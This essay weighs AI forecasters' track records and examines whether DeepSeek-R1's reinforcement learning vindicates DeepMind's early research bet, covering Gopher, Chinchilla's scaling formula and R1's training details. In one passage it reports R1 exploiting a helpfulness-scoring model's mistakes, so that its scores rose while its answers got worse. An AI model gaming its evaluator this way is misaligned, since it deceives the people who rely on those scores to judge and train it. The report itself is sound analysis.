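A person's record should count most on questions like the ones they got right. Amodei, Radford and Sutskever have earned extra attention on what larger models will learn, and Legg has on how the growth of computing power affects the timing of AI. None of them has a record on whether advanced AI will kill people on a large scale, because that question hasn't been settled, so their arguments about it should count for much more than their reputations.

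In 2009 Legg was a researcher with a blog, and in 2017 Amodei was an employee of a nonprofit. Amodei and Hassabis now run laboratories whose income depends partly on what the public believes about AI, so their early records can't show how well they forecast under that pressure.

How much weight to give someone also depends on what you need from them. Garfinkel's essay lists several confident predictions by Yudkowsky that failed. In 1999 he expected nanotechnology, machinery built atom by atom, to arrive by 2010 and probably destroy humanity. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build a transformative AI, probably by 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel admits that he chose failures on purpose, and he concludes that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk more weight than those of other thoughtful researchers. Ngo replied under the essay that a mixed record comes with breaking new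 ground, and that deferring to people is mainly useful for learning which ideas to take seriously. Garfinkel answered that someone can be an unusually innovative thinker without having probabilities that others should adopt.

They are both right, for different purposes. A student looking for a research topic can benefit from an original thinker who exaggerates, but a foundation that divides its money between AI and pandemics can't ignore the exaggeration. If the chance that AI kills everyone is 50 percent, preventing a pandemic that would otherwise end humanity is worth half as much as it would be without the risk from AI, because half the time there would be nobody left to benefit. If the chance is 99.99 percent, preventing the pandemic is worth one ten-thousandth as much. Another commenter used this example against Ngo, who had argued that moderate overconfidence rarely changes funding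 decisions.

Matthews applies his new trust more cautiously than his phrase "much, much more" suggests. He says that he would once have dismissed a forecast of 30 percent annual economic growth, and that he now greets it with extreme scepticism but listens to the argument. He also has better grounds for trusting some members of the community than their worry in 2015. At the end of 2024 Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who both follow AI closely, published forecasts for 2025, and most of them were accurate. Their main error was underestimating AI companies' revenue. Anyone could check these dated, specific predictions within a year, and they are a good reason to listen to Cotra and Wildeford about what AI will do next year.

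## Whether the return of reinforcement learning changes the verdict

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely known *reasoning model*. A reasoning model is a language model trained with reinforcement learning, after pretraining, to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Reinforcement learning was central to DeepMind's original plan, so one can object that DeepMind's bet was early rather than wrong.

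A failed bet was early rather than wrong if the same plan works once circumstances change. A company that went bankrupt selling groceries online in 1999 was early only if the companies that later succeeded sold them in much the same way. The objection that DeepMind was early therefore depends on how closely reasoning models resemble what it set out to build.

### DeepMind's turn to text

By November 2020, six months after OpenAI published its GPT-3 results, DeepMind had collected the text for its own very large language model. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) describe the model, Gopher, in *Scaling Language Models*. It had 280 billion weights. They tested it on 152 tasks, and it beat the best earlier score on about 81 percent of those for which other language models had published results. Larger models did much better at reading comprehension and fact-checking, but size helped less with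 logic and mathematics.

Hassabis co-wrote the paper. Its introduction calls communication in natural language "core to intelligence", although DeepMind's business plan had listed a very similar idea as a mistaken hypothesis. The introduction also cites Legg and Hutter on the link between compressing data and intelligence, an idea from Legg's student days that DeepMind had mostly not pursued. But it describes language models as an ingredient of intelligence, so DeepMind had not concluded that text was enough.

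DeepMind's researchers then asked how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. One of their three methods was to fit the formula

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra error from too small a model, and the third is that from too little text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so on a fixed budget a model twice as big can be trained on only half as much text. The best split between model size and text is the one where shifting compute toward either would not lower the loss.

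All three methods showed that the model and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, each should become about 3.2 times bigger. Kaplan's team had recommended putting most of the increase into the model. Researchers usually make the adjustments to a model's weights smaller as training goes on, and Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to Kaplan's team using the same schedule of adjustments for every model. Results measured partway through a long run were therefore worse than those from a run planned to end at that point, which distorted the comparison between training on more text and training on less.

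To test their result, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It did clearly better on a wide range of tasks and needed much less compute to run. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5 percent, more than seven points above Gopher. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per weight is best only for a fixed amount of training compute. Developers who expect many users now deliberately train small models on far more tokens per weight.

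DeepMind trained both models to predict the next token, without any rewards. It had been late to bet on text prediction, and though the models were good work, they are no evidence that its earlier plan was right.

But Chinchilla gave laboratories a new reason to care about reinforcement learning. Under its rule, a laboratory with 100 times Chinchilla's compute would want ten times the text, or 14 trillion tokens. That is about 10 trillion words, not far short of the 14 trillion Hassabis thought the whole internet contained. A model that learns by attempting problems makes its own training data, so it can keep learning after the text runs out.

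### How DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason

OpenAI did not publish o1's training method in any detail. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and released the weights, which makes its models much better evidence. The simpler of the two, R1-Zero, started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that had learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and electronic books. It then trained like this:

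1. A program gives the model a problem with a known answer, such as a question from a mathematics competition, and tells it to write out its reasoning before the answer.
2. The model makes 16 separate attempts.
3. Another program checks each final answer, and gives 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. There is also a reward for using the required layout, but nobody marks the reasoning.
4. The training program makes the attempts that scored above average more likely and the others less likely.

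The size of each adjustment depends on

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and layout is ignored, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 answers are wrong, no answer is better than average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. The algorithm is a simplified version of the one OpenAI used for Dota.

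R1-Zero's score on AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent. Its attempts also became much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Words like "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek had not trained it on worked examples of this behaviour, though its pretraining text probably contained many.

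R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-solution, and the model did poorly on writing tasks. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in several stages, alternating reinforcement learning with training on written examples. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME and was far better than R1-Zero at everyday requests.

The reinforcement learning took much less compute than the pretraining. Pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, counting six operations per token for each of the 37 billion weights that V3 uses at a time. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 101,000 hours of chip time. Even at a generous 10^15 operations a second per chip, that comes to 3.6 × 10^23 operations, about a ninth as much.

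### Was DeepMind merely early?

R1-Zero supports DeepMind's belief that rewards can teach a system things it would not learn by imitating people. DeepSeek's rewards helped most in logic and mathematics, where Gopher had shown that making a text predictor larger helped least.

One of DeepSeek's intermediate results faintly resembles AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed earlier versions of AlphaGo without training on human games. After training on thousands of readable solutions, DeepSeek's base model scored 59.0 percent on AIME. A round of reinforcement learning then raised its score to 74.0 percent, about 4 points below R1-Zero, which was trained without the solutions. DeepSeek had left them out because it suspected human ways of reasoning would hold the model back. The result fits that suspicion but is weak evidence for it, because the gap is small, later training stages closed it, and DeepSeek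 had also rewarded the model trained on solutions for keeping to one language.

However, R1-Zero could learn from rewards only because it had already learned from text. If a model solves a problem 15.6 percent of the time, there is a 93 percent chance that at least one of its 16 attempts will be right. A network with random weights would write gibberish and almost never earn a reward, much like DQN in Montezuma's Revenge. DeepSeek says that V3's pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, which allowed the model to produce plausible solutions to select from during reinforcement learning.

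Some of DeepSeek's other experiments also show how much depends on the starting model. In its early attempts, models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights gave longer and more repetitive answers without becoming more accurate, while models with 32 billion weights or more improved. DeepSeek concludes that the starting model has to be large enough. But it also applied reinforcement learning to a different model with 7 billion weights, which specialised in mathematics, and that model reached 22.3 percent on AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for the version the model's developers had trained to follow instructions. What a model has already learned seems to matter as well as its size.

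For smaller models, imitation worked better than experience. DeepSeek gave one copy of a 32-billion-weight model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0 percent on AIME. Another copy, trained to imitate 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had produced with R1, scored 72.6 percent. The second copy did well partly because R1 had learned from rewards. The result therefore shows that a system can benefit from another system's experience, not that rewards are unnecessary.

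DeepSeek also tried the best-known part of DeepMind's approach, a search like AlphaGo's, but it did not carry over. A second network judged unfinished solutions, and the program explored the promising ones. This could help a finished model find answers, but DeepSeek could not use it to make the model steadily better. A piece of text can continue in far more ways than a game of Go, and it is hard to tell whether half a proof is going well. DeepSeek warns that its failure doesn't prove the method can't work.

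R1 doesn't support DeepMind's claim about grounding, because its training involved no sight or physical interaction. Its reinforcement learning used only a list of problems and a program that checked the answers. DeepMind recognized the value of rewards early but was wrong about where the agent would get its knowledge. OpenAI shares the credit for rewards, since it also began with reinforcement learning.

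### Another objective that scales

In February 2026, Amodei told Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* that the return of reinforcement learning (RL) hadn't changed his hypothesis about compute, which had always included rewards among the objectives that can absorb more and more training. He said, "We're seeing the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training." As public evidence, he cited other companies' reports that scores on mathematics contests rose in proportion to the logarithm of training time.

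If a model's score rises in a straight line against the logarithm of training compute, each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. A model that goes from 30 percent to 50 and then to 70 should reach 90 with another tenfold increase. The pattern must then break, because scores can't exceed 100 percent. Such a line is therefore weaker evidence than Kaplan's curves, which held over a much wider range of compute. Patel pointed out that there was no publicly known scaling law for reinforcement learning, and Amodei did not offer one.

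Amodei also thinks the range of tasks used in reinforcement learning is broadening, as laboratories move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other kinds of work. He compares this to the broadening of pretraining text from GPT-1's books to GPT-2's web pages.

Patel objected that companies were building practice environments to teach models to use particular programs, such as Excel. He suggested that a system with a real ability to learn would not need them. Amodei replied that the environments are meant to provide enough variety for the model to generalise, just as nobody pretrains a model on every possible sentence. This is a reasonable answer, but it is a prediction, and it would be wrong if models became good at every program they had practised on and stayed bad at the rest.

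He admitted that it is still a puzzle why models need trillions of words and people don't. He suggested, without claiming to know the full answer, that training does some of what evolution did for people, since a brain starts with its regions already connected while a language model starts with random weights.

He put the chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90 percent. Most of his remaining doubt about the technology concerned tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a reason for that doubt. When another model scored R1's answers for helpfulness, R1 could learn to exploit the scoring model's mistakes, raising its scores while its answers got worse. DeepSeek therefore ran that kind of training for only a few hundred steps.

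The compute needed for more reinforcement learning may also become a problem. For R1-Zero, ten times as much reinforcement learning would have less than doubled the total compute, since pretraining used most of it. If a laboratory already divides its compute equally between the two, ten times as much reinforcement learning makes the total 5.5 times as large. Some of the rapid progress since 2024 may have come from scaling up reinforcement learning while it was still a small share of total compute.

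### A combination that neither group planned

R1's training begins with human text and ends with rewards. DeepMind had planned to start with an agent in a simulated world and add language as the agent learned what words referred to. If the summary of Brockman's interview is accurate, OpenAI's early plan was to solve reinforcement learning first and then learning from unlabelled data. Laboratories succeeded by starting with learning from unlabelled data and adding reinforcement learning afterwards.

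Several people had come closer than either plan to describing the combination of prediction and reinforcement learning. Legg's thesis discussed AIXI, which is a sequence predictor with goals and search added. LeCun compared learning from unlabelled data to a cake and reinforcement learning to the cherry on top, which is a fair picture of how DeepSeek divided its compute. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, more than four years before o1, OpenAI suggested training text predictors further with reinforcement learning. But GPT-3 had already worked by then, and this was one of several suggestions.

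This account is the best supported of the three, because DeepSeek's experiments show that reinforcement learning helped a great deal but depended on pretraining. It is compatible with Amodei's view, since a combination nobody planned could still improve smoothly with scale. It conflicts with the claim that DeepMind was merely early, because the models gained from text abilities that DeepMind had expected to come from training in a simulated world.

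### What the researchers now expect

Sutskever now thinks research matters more than scale. In November 2025 he told Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that the field was returning to research, "just with big computers", as quoted by Transformer. He expected another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform what AI can do. This is close to what he wrote to Musk in 2017, when he wanted large computers to find the missing ideas. He left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs a company that depends on finding new ideas before larger rivals do, so he has an interest in new ideas being needed.

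Hassabis has also moved closer to the middle. In January 2025 he listed reasoning, planning at several levels and long-term memory among the things models still lacked, and asked whether a system could invent Go rather than just play it, but he still expected AGI in three to five years. In a podcast interview that Transformer quoted in 2026, he said existing techniques might scale to AGI with some innovation, and gave a roughly 50 percent chance that "one or two big ideas" were still missing. This is a large change from before GPT-3, when DeepMind's leaders wrote as if many inventions were still needed.

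David Silver, who led DeepMind's research on reinforcement learning from 2013 to 2026, has stayed closest to the original bet. In April 2026 he raised more than $1 billion for a new company, Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build systems that learn from experience without imitating human data. The company has no product yet. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, is his best precedent because it beat the strongest chess programs without studying human games, although chess has exact rules and a clear winner.

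Sutton taught Silver and founded the company Oak Lab with another former student, Khurram Javed. In 2026 he said in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that language models are both a positive and a negative example of his bitter lesson. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they rely on human writing, which is finite. He thinks the world is so much more complicated than any mind or simulator that an agent must keep learning for as long as it acts. Language models don't, because their weights stay fixed while people use them.

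This objection differs from DeepMind's old one about grounding. Javed said in the same conversation that any amount of pretraining is fine if the model keeps learning afterwards. He also mentioned that Cursor, which makes programming tools, already updates one of its models from its users' behaviour, though only in large batches. Oak Lab hopes to update a model from one person's experience without destroying what the model has already learned. If that worked on a pretrained language model, it would support Sutton's view about continual learning and count against his 2025 claim that such models start in the wrong place. Javed expects, however, that the method would need a model trained from scratch. Sutton also mentioned that he had been talking to the hosts, who are venture capitalists, about investing, so both men had a reason to present the gap as large and their solution as close.

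### Experiments that could decide between the accounts

The most useful experiment would be to train copies of the same network with equal total compute, one with only pretraining, one with only reinforcement learning, and others with a mixture. DeepSeek's figures of 15.6 and 77.9 percent are for the base model and the same model after extra training, so they don't show what would have happened if DeepSeek had used the extra compute to train on more text, or had started from random weights.

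The choice of tasks would affect the result. A network that was never trained on English will fail a mathematics exam written in English, and one trained only on human games may start with a handicap in Go. Puzzles in a small invented programming language would be fairer, since every copy would have to learn the language from scratch. If reinforcement learning alone caught up as compute increased, DeepMind's bet would look early rather than wrong. Training on text would look essential if reinforcement learning alone stayed far behind on everything except games.

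Two other experiments would test narrower claims:

- Researchers could pretrain one network on text and another on video or simulated worlds, then give both the same reinforcement learning. If the second network became better at planning and at unfamiliar tasks, DeepMind's argument about grounding would recover some of its force.
- A laboratory could publish a curve that shows how scores rise with reinforcement learning on kinds of task that it had kept out of training. Amodei should expect steady gains. If the gains stopped at the edge of what the model had practised, Patel's objection about special environments would look right.

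Results from the leading commercial models can't replace these experiments, because the companies don't publish enough about how they trained the models. In DeepSeek's comparison, OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2 percent on AIME and R1 scored 79.8, but the entries for o1's size and design are blank. OpenAI could have reached that score with a better pretrained model, more reinforcement learning, better problems or longer attempts at each answer. When a company releases a stronger model, it has usually changed several of these at once. Even the division of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning is mostly rumour. Sutskever said in November 2025 that companies now used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, but he attributed this to what people say on Twitter.

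Published methods don't remove every difficulty either. DeepSeek found that some of the web pages in V3's pretraining text contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned some of its reasoning from those answers. To rule this out, DeepSeek repeated the experiment on the 7-billion-weight mathematics model, which its developers had released in August 2024, a month before o1. That model improved too, so its gains can't have come simply from reasoning copied from o1, but its training text still included a great deal of mathematics written by people.
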